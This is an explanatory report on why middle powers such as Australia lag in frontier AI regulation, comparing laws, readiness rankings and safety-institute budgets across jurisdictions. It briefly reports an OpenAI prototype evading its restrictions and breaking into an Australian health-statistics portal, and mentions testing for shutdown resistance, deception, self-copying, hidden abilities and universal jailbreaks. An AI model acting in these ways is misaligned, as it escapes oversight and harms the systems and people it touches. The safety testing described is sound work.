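# Why middle powers such as Australia fall behind in AI regulation, and what they can do about it

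## What a middle power is in AI, and three ways it can fall behind

Most advanced economies rely on AI models built by companies in the United States and China. Their governments want the benefits of these models and answer to voters for the harms, but the companies operate under another country's law. Australia is in this position, and Australians have argued for years about whether their country handles it worse than others. In November 2023, after Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk from a summit in Britain, Science Media Centre published expert reactions in *Australia signs international AI declaration* (2023). Among them, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, wrote that Australia "sadly remains at the back of the pack" in both its spending on AI and its handling of the risks.

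As of December 2026, Australia has an AI safety institute and has passed an online safety law that covers chatbots, but it has no law specifically for the companies that train the most capable models. On 10 November the government announced that it would write one and create a regulator to enforce it. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman, the announcement came without a draft bill or a starting date.

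On the day of the announcement, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia "a first mover in this space" (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). He was referring to compulsory incident reports and outside testing of models, which few governments require, whereas Walsh had in mind small budgets and a public consultation that had gone unanswered. Which of them is closer to the truth depends on what a country in Australia's position could do.

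### Frontier models, compute and safety institutes

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering questions, whereas older systems did a single job, such as reading X-rays. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and it loses that status as better ones arrive. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

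Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, using enormous quantities of text and other data. Compute is the computing power needed to train a model and then to run it. Lawmakers use compute to set thresholds because they can measure it, whereas capability has no agreed scale. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the stricter European duties, unless its maker rebuts the presumption, but does not count as a frontier model in California. Both thresholds are imperfect proxies for capability, because training methods improve and a newer model below a threshold can easily outperform an older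 one above it.

Australia has not set a numerical threshold for frontier AI. The government describes it as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", which conveys the idea but is too vague for a company to tell whether the planned law will apply to it.

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models and advises government. Britain founded its institute in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Lundie (2025), in *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, lists its functions as technical evaluations, basic research and the exchange of information. The evaluations include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find how it fails, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, such as make a weapon. The institute tests only the models that companies choose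 to submit, and it cannot order changes after a bad result. Such institutes usually work this way around the world. Australia announced its own in November 2025 and now proposes to add a regulator that can impose penalties.

### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. They have tried defining it by military strength, regional influence, behaviour in international bodies, and whether a country describes itself as one. Writers on AI have narrowed the term in two ways.

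One way to define a middle power in AI is by wealth. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, the policy writer Anton Leicht uses the term for advanced economies that have some prospect of a useful niche beside the two AI powers, the United States and China. His shorthand is the G20 without those two countries. This is easy to apply and includes Australia, but it leaves out Singapore and Taiwan. Omitting Taiwan is odd in a definition meant for AI, because so much of the world's chip industry is there.

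The other way to define a middle power is by its position in the AI economy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a jurisdiction as a middle power if it hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how developers' models reach people, through its market, regional influence or rule-making. The paper uses this definition partly because a wealth test would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which have drafted, but not enacted, some of the most demanding duties on AI companies in the group. The resulting group is very mixed. When the paper scored its members out of ten on factors such as economic weight, defence, computing resources and diplomacy, France came first with 8.15 and Kenya last with 3.42. Australia came ninth of the nineteen countries with 6.18, and its lowest score was 2.81, for resources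 and computing infrastructure.

A country's position in AI is a much better guide than its wealth to the difficulty it faces in regulating the technology. France and Kenya have little else in common, but both must govern models made abroad by companies they can neither license nor tax. A regulator in Canberra has the same difficulty.

France and Canada fit awkwardly among the middle powers because Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting a frontier developer only if a company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to outside estimates. Both companies fall below the threshold, so both countries stay in the group. This seems right for now, but it depends on outside estimates and on a threshold that stays fixed while the frontier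 moves. One large training run by Mistral would take France out of the group by this definition, even if the model still trailed the American ones. It is unclear whether France would gain anything from that, since the binding AI rules that apply there come from the European Union.

The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models, began as a London company and still has its headquarters there, though Google bought it in 2014. Britain is nevertheless one of the twenty jurisdictions in the study. This is defensible because, commercially, the developer is Google, a Californian company that owns the laboratory, pays for its compute and decides what to sell and where. But "can neither license nor tax" is not quite true of Britain. Parliament could tax the London business, send inspectors to it and regulate its researchers, while Australia can do none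 of this to any developer of comparable importance. It is unclear how much these powers are worth, because Google could move sensitive projects to California, and Britain has not yet tested them by placing a binding duty on any developer of general-purpose models. It is probably fair to call Britain a middle power with better access than the rest.

### Where a government can place a rule

A rule about an AI model can apply when a company trains the model, when the company offers it in a country, or when someone uses it.

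A model gets its capabilities during training. In an example from Schwab and colleagues, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and the safety tuning that follows. The result carries over to every product later built on the model. Rules at this stage might require a developer to protect the weights from theft or to test for dangerous abilities before release. They are attractive because they apply before any harm occurs.

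Rules at the point of offer set conditions for entering a market. Australia's planned law would do this. Ministers said it would cover all frontier companies "that wish to operate in Australia", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

Rules on use apply to the people and businesses that use a model. Brazil's electoral court made one in 2026 about synthetic campaign material, which binds whoever distributes the material but not the model's developer. Much fraud and privacy law works the same way, whatever the technology. The weakness of such rules is that authorities can usually punish misuse only after it has happened.

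The boundaries are not always clear in practice. Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed in November 2026, requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm. WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law* puts the maximum fine at 5% of a company's global revenue. The duty concerns the service as Australians use it, so it is closer to regulating use than training, but it falls on the company and applies before harm occurs.

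A country without a frontier developer has little control over training because its regulators can't easily reach the company. They rely on sending in inspectors, suspending licences and calling directors to account, which all assume that the company's premises and people are within reach. OpenAI, for example, trains its models elsewhere. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht describes 193 countries that have no frontier developer of their own "to tax and regulate", and he thinks they are more exposed to disruption from AI than the Americans who build it.

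In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model, still in training, got around its restrictions and broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI told the government in September. The prototype was not on sale in Australia or anywhere else, so neither a condition on selling that model nor a rule for its customers would have applied. A duty on the whole company, triggered by its sale of other models in the country, can cover such a case. The government's proposal seems to take this route, since the duties it lists include security controls "across all stages of development and deployment".

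A condition for entering a market can therefore affect how models are trained, at least on paper. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that if a vital market sets terms that a developer can meet only by changing how it builds its models, those terms amount to regulation of development, whatever lawyers call them. Leicht doubts that the terms would survive, because he expects the developer to enlist the American government against any rule that became a real burden. This was tested on a small scale in November 2026, when the American ambassador complained that the online safety bill would burden American companies disproportionately. Parliament passed the bill the next day, which counts somewhat against Leicht, although passing a law is easier than fining an American company under it.

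Entry conditions may also fail to change the model itself. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for the countries that ask for them, which costs little compared with training, so conditions about paperwork don't affect how the model is trained. Only a condition that requires a different model, or outside access to the model before release, could do more.

A middle power can also gain some control over AI by hosting the data centres it depends on. OpenAI is involved in building a very large one on the edge of Sydney. If a company trained a model there, Australia would have premises to inspect. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee has already recommended that companies training models in Australia disclose what data they use. For models trained offshore, the committee suggested relying on the international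 network of safety institutes, which in effect means relying on another government's access. However, many data centres only run finished models, and hosting one of these gives a country no say over how the models were made.

### Money, time and control

"Behind" can mean at least three things for such a country, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

The money gap is the difference between what a country spends on AI research, computing and safety and what comparable countries spend. Walsh's 2023 complaint was largely about this gap. He wrote that other countries were investing billions of dollars while Australia invested tens of millions and quietly shelved some of what it had announced.

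The time gap is policy lag, the time between a government recognising that it needs rules and binding rules taking effect. Walsh complained about this too, and in February 2026 he was still urging the government to regulate, according to UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026). By then ministers had proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI and abandoned them. In July 2026, White & Case's *Australian AI Update* gave early 2027 as the date for the new legislation. A long lag is not obviously a failure. Nataliya Ilyushina of RMIT University, who commented alongside Walsh in 2023, thought the neglected danger was slow adoption, and warned that too much regulation would hold back small businesses and vulnerable groups. Someone who agrees with her will see some delays as prudent, and the length of the lag can't show whether they are right.

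The control gap is the difference between what a government needs from the developers its country depends on and what it can make them do. This includes giving access to their models. Leicht notes that when Anthropic first released its Mythos model to a short list of organisations in April 2026, no firm or government outside the United States was on the list. Walsh did not raise control in 2023, and it is the hardest gap for a country to close on its own. A government can spend more or pass bills faster, but access to a model and the right to inspect it depend on a foreign company and its government. More spending and faster legislation may help indirectly, for example by producing testers whom developers are willing to let in.

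Britain is ahead in one way and behind in another. Its AI institute had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in late 2025, according to Australian campaigners who cited the figures as a standard for Australia to meet (EIN Presswire, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement*, 2025). But Britain trails on binding rules. Schwab and colleagues found twelve British provisions in force that bear on general-purpose AI, all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the company that makes the model. South Korea had already legislated such duties.

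## How to tell whether a country's AI rules are behind

A government can publish a great deal about AI without obliging anyone to do anything. By July 2026 Australia had more provisions on general-purpose AI than any other middle power outside the European Union, yet none of them placed a binding duty on a company that builds such models. A count of documents would put Australia near the front, and a count of duties on developers would not. Five questions give a fairer comparison:

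1. Does a binding instrument on AI exist?
2. Does it cover general-purpose models and the companies that make them?
3. Can anyone enforce it?
4. Is it in force?
5. Can the state test a model itself?

An instrument here means any official document that sets rules or policy, from a statute to a guideline. Lawyers call statutes and the regulations made under them hard law because they are binding, and call guidance, codes and ministerial notices soft law. A document's wording is a poor guide to which kind it is. Schwab and colleagues collected 94 provisions that use mandatory language, and most of them are in documents that create no enforceable duty.

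The coverage of a country's AI rules depends on who has duties under them. In Brazil, a binding 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice sets rules for generative AI in the courts. Although it concerns general-purpose AI, it places duties only on the courts, not on the models' developers.

Enforcement is easiest to check in the rules on incident reporting. A working duty to report specifies who receives the report, what event triggers it, the deadline, and the consequence for failing to report. Without a deadline, it is hard to say when a company broke the rule. Of the 27 reporting provisions that the same researchers found, only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazilian courts.

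Counting only laws in force excludes some of the strictest AI rules. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would put mandatory duties on AI model providers, but none has passed. Brazil's has been before the legislature for more than three years.

Testing is on the list because a state can do it without an AI law, as Britain does. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the study have a public body responsible for testing. Only the EU's AI Office, the arm of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can act on a bad result. The five answers are better kept separate than added into one score, because neither a good institute nor a good law makes up for the lack of the other.

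### A count of the rules in twenty jurisdictions

The figures above come from a working paper that its authors believe is the first to compare middle powers' rules provision by provision. It covers the EU and nineteen countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The researchers chose from places that met their definition of a middle power, and wanted a spread across nine regions and official texts that the team could mostly read. Because they picked the sample by judgement, its averages do not describe middle powers in general.

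The team searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using the same search terms everywhere. They included an instrument if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it contained rules aimed at risks specific to such models. After they excluded defence and national security, voluntary commitments by industry, and court judgments, 101 instruments remained.

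Within each one, the researchers recorded provisions in four areas:

- the assessment of systemic risk, meaning harm that could disrupt a whole sector or society
- testing and verification
- prohibitions, and the monitoring that goes with them
- the reporting of serious incidents

For each provision, the researchers recorded who bears the duty and how firmly the text states it. When a completed search of a jurisdiction found no rule in an area, they recorded an absence, to distinguish it from missing data. The dataset has 587 records, made up of 382 provisions and 205 absences. An AI model proposed the coding for most records, and a researcher checked each one against the source. Nobody on the team could read Korean well, so they used machine-assisted translation with further checks for Korean texts. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

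Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are binding. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. A comparison also has to check what the binding provisions cover. Brazil's 18, for example, come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules, and none of them requires model developers to do anything.

The gap between the number of provisions and the number that are binding is widest for testing, where the study found 136 provisions, six of them binding. Four of those six require someone to carry out an evaluation. Two of the four apply to companies that build models, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law. Under 90 of the 136, the party being tested can do the testing itself. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 target a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. Only the bans on capabilities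 let an inspector check for a breach before a model is released.

The paper is inconsistent about which jurisdictions legally require developers to evaluate their models. The abstract lists only the EU, while the detailed findings add Korea, under Article 30 of its act. The detailed findings are probably more reliable because they cite the article and specify whom it binds.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the counts. The researchers made one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline scores higher than a short statute. They built their four areas partly from EU law, which helps the EU come out as the most complete. They coded what the texts require and did not check whether anyone complies.

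Australia has 13 instruments, ten of them soft law, with 45 provisions in total, one more than Britain. It is one of five jurisdictions with more than one provision in each of the four areas, although only two of its 45 concern incident reporting. More than half of its 25 provisions on testing come from one state, New South Wales, whose assessment framework is mandatory for state agencies. The framework includes questions about whether a system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. Very few governments ask this, but New South Wales asks it about the systems its own agencies use. Australia's binding rules all belong to the law of a particular field. The main example is a 2024 online safety standard, which applies to the supplier of an internet service and not to the maker of the model behind it.

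Of the nineteen countries, only South Korea, France and Germany had binding duties on model developers in force in July 2026, and the French and German duties come from EU law. Australia had none, which put it behind those three but level with the other fifteen.

### Why Australia ranks ninth for readiness without an AI law

People who think Australia is doing well often cite rankings of "AI readiness". The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the best known one for governments, the Government AI Readiness Index, which is meant to measure how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. The 2025 edition, the latest listed in October 2026, scored 195 countries on 69 indicators under six headings: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026).

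Australia ranked 9th, behind Britain (3rd), South Korea (5th) and Singapore (7th) but ahead of Canada (12th), Japan (14th) and Taiwan (31st). New Zealand is 37th in the full table but 38th in the text. Australia scored the maximum of 100 for policy capacity, as did Britain, Egypt and Serbia.

A country without an AI law can score well on the index because of what its pillars reward. The policy pillar rewards a clear national vision, money to carry it out, and international cooperation. Iida and colleagues credit Australia's score to its National AI Plan, which leaves AI largely to existing law. The government dropped its proposed mandatory rules in December 2025, weeks before the corrected edition of the index appeared, with no visible damage to the score. The governance pillar rewards principles that a government promotes, including through its own practice, and Iida and colleagues deliberately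 treat soft law as a legitimate alternative to legislation. Britain, which has no general AI law, scored 92.27 for governance, slightly higher than South Korea, which has one and scored 90.73.

This is a reasonable way to measure what governments are able to do, but it doesn't show whether their AI rules are behind. If anything, Australia's rank is evidence against the excuse that it has no AI law because its government lacks the capacity to write and run one.

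A country's infrastructure score depends heavily on how the index is built. Oxford Insights gives Australia 70.02 for AI infrastructure and Taiwan 57.03. In the composite score from Schwab and colleagues, Australia's mark for resources and computing is less than half of Taiwan's 6.49, because they count the chip industry. Neither score is wrong, since the two indexes measure different things. Comparisons between years are also risky, because the Oxford index changed its central question for the 2025 edition. China rose from 23rd to 8th that year, and it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from changes in China rather than changes in the index.

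Stanford University's ranking measures the size and liveliness of a country's AI sector. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) covers 36 countries and combines 42 indicators in eight groups, with weights chosen by a panel of experts. The next release, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2024* by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, extended the data through 2024. The United States led the latest ranking with 78.60, followed by China with 36.95 and India with 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. A high rank does not show that a country has extensive AI rules, since India has only one binding provision on general-purpose AI. The next update is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

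The International Monetary Fund also publishes an AI Preparedness Index, which scores countries from 0 to 1. Schwab and colleagues included it in a composite score, along with the Oxford ranking and parts of the Stanford one, and found that the composite matched poorly with the rules they had found. Japan came third of nineteen on the composite but has no binding provisions on general-purpose AI, while Brazil came twelfth and has eighteen.

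Other assessments of Australia measure different things. In February 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), a federal body, announced that Australia had come second of 42 countries in the OECD's index of digital government, which concerns the foundations for running public services online. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that the Tech Policy Design Institute's assessment found strengths but also a need to secure computing power for research and public-interest work. None of these rankings is evidence that Australia's AI rules are adequate, so ministers who cite them for that purpose are not answering criticism of the rules.

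### The laws of the European Union, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the fullest set of duties on model developers. A company whose model carries systemic risk must assess the risks, red-team the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the company to fix, restrict or withdraw it. Companies that breach their duties can face administrative fines.

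Much of the practical detail is in a 2025 code of practice, which covers risks such as losing control of a model or a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction. The code binds only the companies that sign it. There are no formal technical standards yet for general-purpose models, and companies that followed such standards would be legally presumed to comply. The act also does not require outsiders to do the testing.

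The act's duties on general-purpose models were in force by 30 July 2026. In March 2026, *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) described Europe as struggling to implement the act's rules on high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of 2026, has since changed some procedures. Some providers now report incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through member states, but the reporting deadlines are the same.

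South Korea is the only one of the nineteen countries to have written its own binding duties for model developers. Its Framework Act dates from January 2025 and the Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details, from January 2026. Both were in force by July 2026. The act requires "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that deploy AI, to assess and manage risks. The strictest duties apply only to models that meet the decree's compute threshold, which is the same as California's, are state of the art, and pass a test of severity. The Korean category is therefore much narrower than the European one.

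The Korean act names no catastrophic risks, such as weapons or loss of control, and does not cover AI built solely for defence or national security. It also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Financial companies have one under voluntary guidelines from their regulator, and in July 2026 the government was consulting on a notice for developers above the compute threshold that might fill part of the gap. Schwab and colleagues judge that only the EU links model assessments to an enforceable next step. On their reading, Korea gets a clear yes for having a binding law in force that covers model developers, and a weaker yes for enforcement.

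Japan and Taiwan also have new AI laws, which Bello y Villarino and Fraser list beside Korea's. They write that governments in the region are passing such laws mainly to give themselves powers to respond when they think it necessary. Schwab and colleagues, however, record no hard law in Japan and only two sector-specific statutes in Taiwan. Both sources can be right, because Schwab and colleagues count only text aimed at general-purpose AI, and a general AI law may contain none.

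Japan has only guidance on general-purpose models. The government's guideline on buying generative AI, revised in June 2026, requires tests before a system goes into use and again after a major update. It binds only companies that sell to the government. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so it may have much more effect than its legal status suggests.

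Taiwan's two statutes deal mostly with prohibited uses, and police and sectoral authorities do the monitoring. The rules tend to require steps to prevent a harm, so a company can comply fully even if the harm then occurs. Under a non-binding framework from July 2026, sectoral authorities are to classify AI risks in fifteen domains. Taiwan does not require serious incidents to be reported.

The table lists these four alongside Australia and its other usual comparators. The ranks come from Iida and colleagues, and the other entries, except New Zealand's, come from Schwab and colleagues, as of 30 July 2026.

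| Jurisdiction | Readiness rank | Binding rules on general-purpose AI | Binding duty on model developers | Public body that tests models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Not ranked (France 2, Germany 6) | AI Act, as amended | Yes | AI Office, with enforcement powers |
| South Korea | 5 | Framework Act and decree | Yes | Yes, without enforcement powers |
| Japan | 14 | None | No | Yes, without enforcement powers |
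| Taiwan | 31 | Two sectoral laws | No | None |
| United Kingdom | 3 | Two sectoral laws | No | Yes, without enforcement powers |
| Canada | 12 | A few provisions, no AI statute | No | Yes, without enforcement powers |
| Singapore | 7 | Three laws, two of them sectoral | No | Yes, without enforcement powers |
| New Zealand | 37 | Not in the study | Not in the study | Yes, according to the index |
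| Australia | 9 | Sectoral rules, mainly online safety | No | Yes, without enforcement powers |

New Zealand was the only OECD member without a national AI strategy until it published one in 2025. Canada has a voluntary code for AI companies, but a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that it has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

### Australia in November 2023, April 2026 and December 2026

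Australia's position at three dates shows how the five questions work. By November 2023 it had signed the Bletchley Declaration and held a public consultation, neither of which binds companies. By April 2026 it had the online safety standard and had announced a safety institute, which was still recruiting in March. By December 2026 Parliament had passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, and the government had announced a law for frontier developers.

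| Question | November 2023 | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding instrument on AI | No | Yes, for online services | Yes, for online services |
| Covers developers of general-purpose models | No | No | No, but the government has announced a law |
| Someone can enforce it | Nothing to enforce | Yes, against the services | Yes, against the services, with larger fines in prospect |
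| In force | Nothing in force | Yes, the 2024 standard | Yes, the 2024 standard; the new act passed only in November |
| State can test a model | No | Not yet | Partly, if the developer agrees |

Australia had no binding duties on model developers at any of the three dates, but whether that put it behind depends on the date. In November 2023 no country in the study had such duties, because the EU and Korean laws date from 2024 and 2025. So when Toby Walsh placed Australia at the back of the pack, he had a case on spending and plans, but hardly on developer duties. By April 2026 a small group of countries had these duties, and Australia had fallen behind because it still had none.

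The fifth answer has improved the most. Weatherall reported that by July 2026 the institute was working with the Gradient Institute on what happens when AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) interact. It was also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on making AI systems act in line with their users' goals. Its formal tasks are to test new models, help regulators respond to what it finds, and represent Australia's interests in international work.

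Australia can't be the "first mover" Albanese spoke of on incident reports or testing, because the EU already requires both from frontier developers. If the planned law does make outside testing compulsory, it will go further than the EU's, which lets developers test their own models, and Australia could still be early on that point.

### Whether old law in active use protects people better

The five questions favour countries with statutes, but a statute nobody enforces may protect people less than an old law in the hands of an active regulator. There is a good deal of evidence for this. Schwab and colleagues found that some of the provisions that are strongest in practice are guidance from financial regulators. Four financial instruments, from Britain, Israel, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, contain 15 of the 55 soft-law provisions backed by a body with enforcement powers. A bank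 that ignores such guidance can expect its supervisor to raise the matter, and in the Emirates it risks its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency only recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI.

Strict statutes can be surprisingly weak by comparison. Of the 39 absolute bans in the study, 27 name no way of detecting a breach.

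However, the argument holds only if the regulator already has power over the company and the old law covers the harm. Financial supervision works because banks need licences, but a frontier developer in California doesn't need one from an Australian regulator. Old reporting duties also apply only to the events they were written for. If a model failed badly without leaking personal data, interrupting a service or producing a suspicious payment, nobody would have to report it.

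Australia has relied on existing law to regulate AI but has not used it much. In March 2026, Bello y Villarino and Fraser found almost no test cases on AI in negligence, administrative, discrimination or consumer law. They argue that these laws are hard to apply to AI because it is difficult to establish why a system did what it did, and therefore who is liable. They say agencies would also need money and a degree of coordination that Australia has not seen so far. They had argued against relying on existing law before the government chose to, so they are not neutral, but the shortage of cases can be checked independently.

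A fair comparison should therefore credit old law where a regulator can point to cases, penalties or changed behaviour, as the Chilean agency can, and hold new statutes to the same test. The European and Korean duties on model developers are very recent, and Schwab and colleagues did not study enforcement, so their count can't show whether either law has changed what developers do. They also cite a warning that the EU's AI Office lacks the resources for its job, which might leave companies to lead in implementing the code of practice.

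## How to compare what countries spend on AI safety and capability

A state's ability to test AI models for itself depends partly on money, which was much of what Toby Walsh complained about in 2023. Governments publish many figures on AI spending, but ministers choose which sums and how many years to include, so two headline totals rarely measure the same thing. A useful comparison breaks down each total before dividing it by population or GDP.

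A comparison of AI spending should start with what the money is for. The technology trade body techUK counted more than £700 million for AI in Britain's October 2026 Budget (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). It put more than £415 million of this under AI security, but only £120 million goes to the AI Security Institute, which tests models. The rest of the security money pays for a biosecurity programme (£165 million), a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure (£70 million) and a cyber defence scheme (£60 million). These may be good projects, but they mostly use AI to protect the country from other threats, so a comparison of safety testing should count only the £120 million, about a sixth of the total.

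The next step is to check whether the money is new. The British government first announced a scheme to buy technology from AI start-ups as a £100 million competition. techUK then listed £80 million for it in the Budget, and in December 2026 the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* called it a £180 million programme. The last figure is apparently the sum of the other two, so adding all three would give £360 million, twice the real amount.

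The period a figure covers matters as much. An opinion piece in Mint credits the British institute with £240 million from the government in 2025 "and an annual budget of about £66 million". The £240 million is £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to the spending plans that DSIT (2025), Britain's science and technology department, published in October 2025. The £66 million was the budget for 2025/26 alone, so the institute did not receive £306 million for 2025, as a reader could easily conclude. The £240 million is also part of the £2 billion that ministers set aside for their AI action plan in June 2025, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported, so it should not be added to that either.

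### The Australian and British institutes

In an April 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) reported that its AI Safety Institute had a budget of A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The four-year budget averages A$7.45 million a year. The later figure is 6% higher, which is roughly what two and a half years of ordinary inflation would add, so the government has planned for an institute of constant size. The institute was still recruiting in March 2026, so it probably spent much less than A$7.45 million in its first year and will have somewhat more in each of the next three.

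The British figures need more care. The AI Security Institute's website gives its funding as £66 million per financial year and does not mention the drop to £60 million. DSIT described the lower sum as enough to maintain current operations, though it is a 9% cut in cash terms and a larger one after inflation. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an "additional £120 million" without giving a period. If the institute spends it evenly over the four years to 2029/30, its annual budget rises to £90 million. If it spends the money evenly over three years from 2027/28, the budget rises to £100 million.

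The table compares each of these British budgets with Australia's A$7.45 million. It uses rounded figures for the exchange rate (A$2 to the pound, near the market rate of recent years), population (28 million in Australia, 70 million in Britain) and GDP (A$2.8 trillion in Australia, £3 trillion in Britain).

| British annual budget | In Australian dollars | Ratio to Australia, total | Ratio per head | Ratio per unit of GDP |
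|---|---|---|---|---|
| £66m (2025/26) | A$132m | 17.7 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| £60m (plan from 2026/27, before the increase) | A$120m | 16.1 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| £90m (£120m spread over four years) | A$180m | 24.2 | 9.7 | 11.3 |
| £100m (£120m spread over three years) | A$200m | 26.8 | 10.7 | 12.5 |

The ratios for total and per-person spending depend on the exchange rate. At A$1.90 to the pound, for example, 17.7 becomes 16.8. The GDP ratio is unaffected because each budget is divided by a GDP in its own currency. That makes it the safest of the three to quote.

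Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, wrote in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (April 2026) that the British institute receives 16 times as much as Australia's. She did not show the working, but £240 million at A$2 to the pound is A$480 million, 16 times the A$30 million she gave for Australia. Both are four-year totals, so they were comparable when she wrote. The British increase has since raised the ratio to about 24 or more. Per head of population, the gap she described was a little over six to one.

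Spending relative to GDP or population is the better measure of how seriously a government takes AI safety, because a country of 28 million can't be expected to spend what a country of 70 million does. Total spending is more useful for judging what the institute can do, because attacking a frontier model for a month to find its weaknesses costs about the same in Canberra as in London, and the testers compete for jobs in the same international market.

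Chaney proposed up to A$100 million a year for the Australian institute. That is about A$3.60 per resident, compared with A$1.90 in Britain in 2025/26, or A$2.60 if the extra £120 million lasts four years. To match the higher British figure, Australia would need to spend A$72 million a year per head of population, or A$84 million as a share of GDP. Her proposal exceeds both amounts, though it is little more than half of the higher British budget in total. It is defensible if the aim is to test frontier models, but harder to defend if the aim is only to catch up with Britain.

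Australia had not made such a commitment by the start of December 2026. The May 2026 budget included up to A$70 million for "AI Accelerator" grants, according to Information Age's *Federal budget 2026* (2026), but these support AI development by businesses and researchers. Piper Alderman reported that the parliamentary committee on AI was still recommending more money for the institute late in the year.

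### Canada, Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Britain spends unusually heavily on its AI safety institute compared with countries like Australia and Canada. Canada's 2024 budget gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. That is about C$0.24 per resident, against A$0.27 in Australia, and about C$3.20 per million dollars of GDP, against A$2.70. On these figures, for its size, Australia spends about as much on its institute as Canada does.

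Singapore's spending is harder to compare. In 2022 its government put S$50 million into the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which it later designated as its AI safety institute. Over five years that would be more than S$1.60 a year for each resident, close to the British level. But the government set up the centre to work on trust technologies in general, including ways of sharing data without exposing personal details. The total does not show how much pays for testing AI models, so it should not go in the table beside Britain's £66 million.

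Japan's AI safety institute is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea's is inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. These agencies can supply premises, administrators and sometimes researchers from their own budgets, so a small sum for the institute may buy more than the same sum would in Australia. For these two countries, the number of full-time technical staff would be a better comparison than spending.

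### What Britain's money has bought

The British institute has 100 or more technical staff, and several of its leaders came from the companies whose models they now test. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Australia has very few people with that experience, and it would have to compete for them with both the developers and Britain.

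By December 2025 these staff had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Testing began in November 2023, so this is a little more than one model a month. Adam Beaumont directs the institute and has reason to present it well, but developers could easily contradict the number if it were wrong.

Some of the work found faults that companies could then fix. The institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test safeguards against biological misuse and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. An exercise with the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, although that count probably includes many attacks that exploit the same weakness. The institute has also built a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy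 itself, tried out ways to catch models that hide their abilities during tests, and published an experiment in *Science* with more than 76,000 participants on how AI persuades people.

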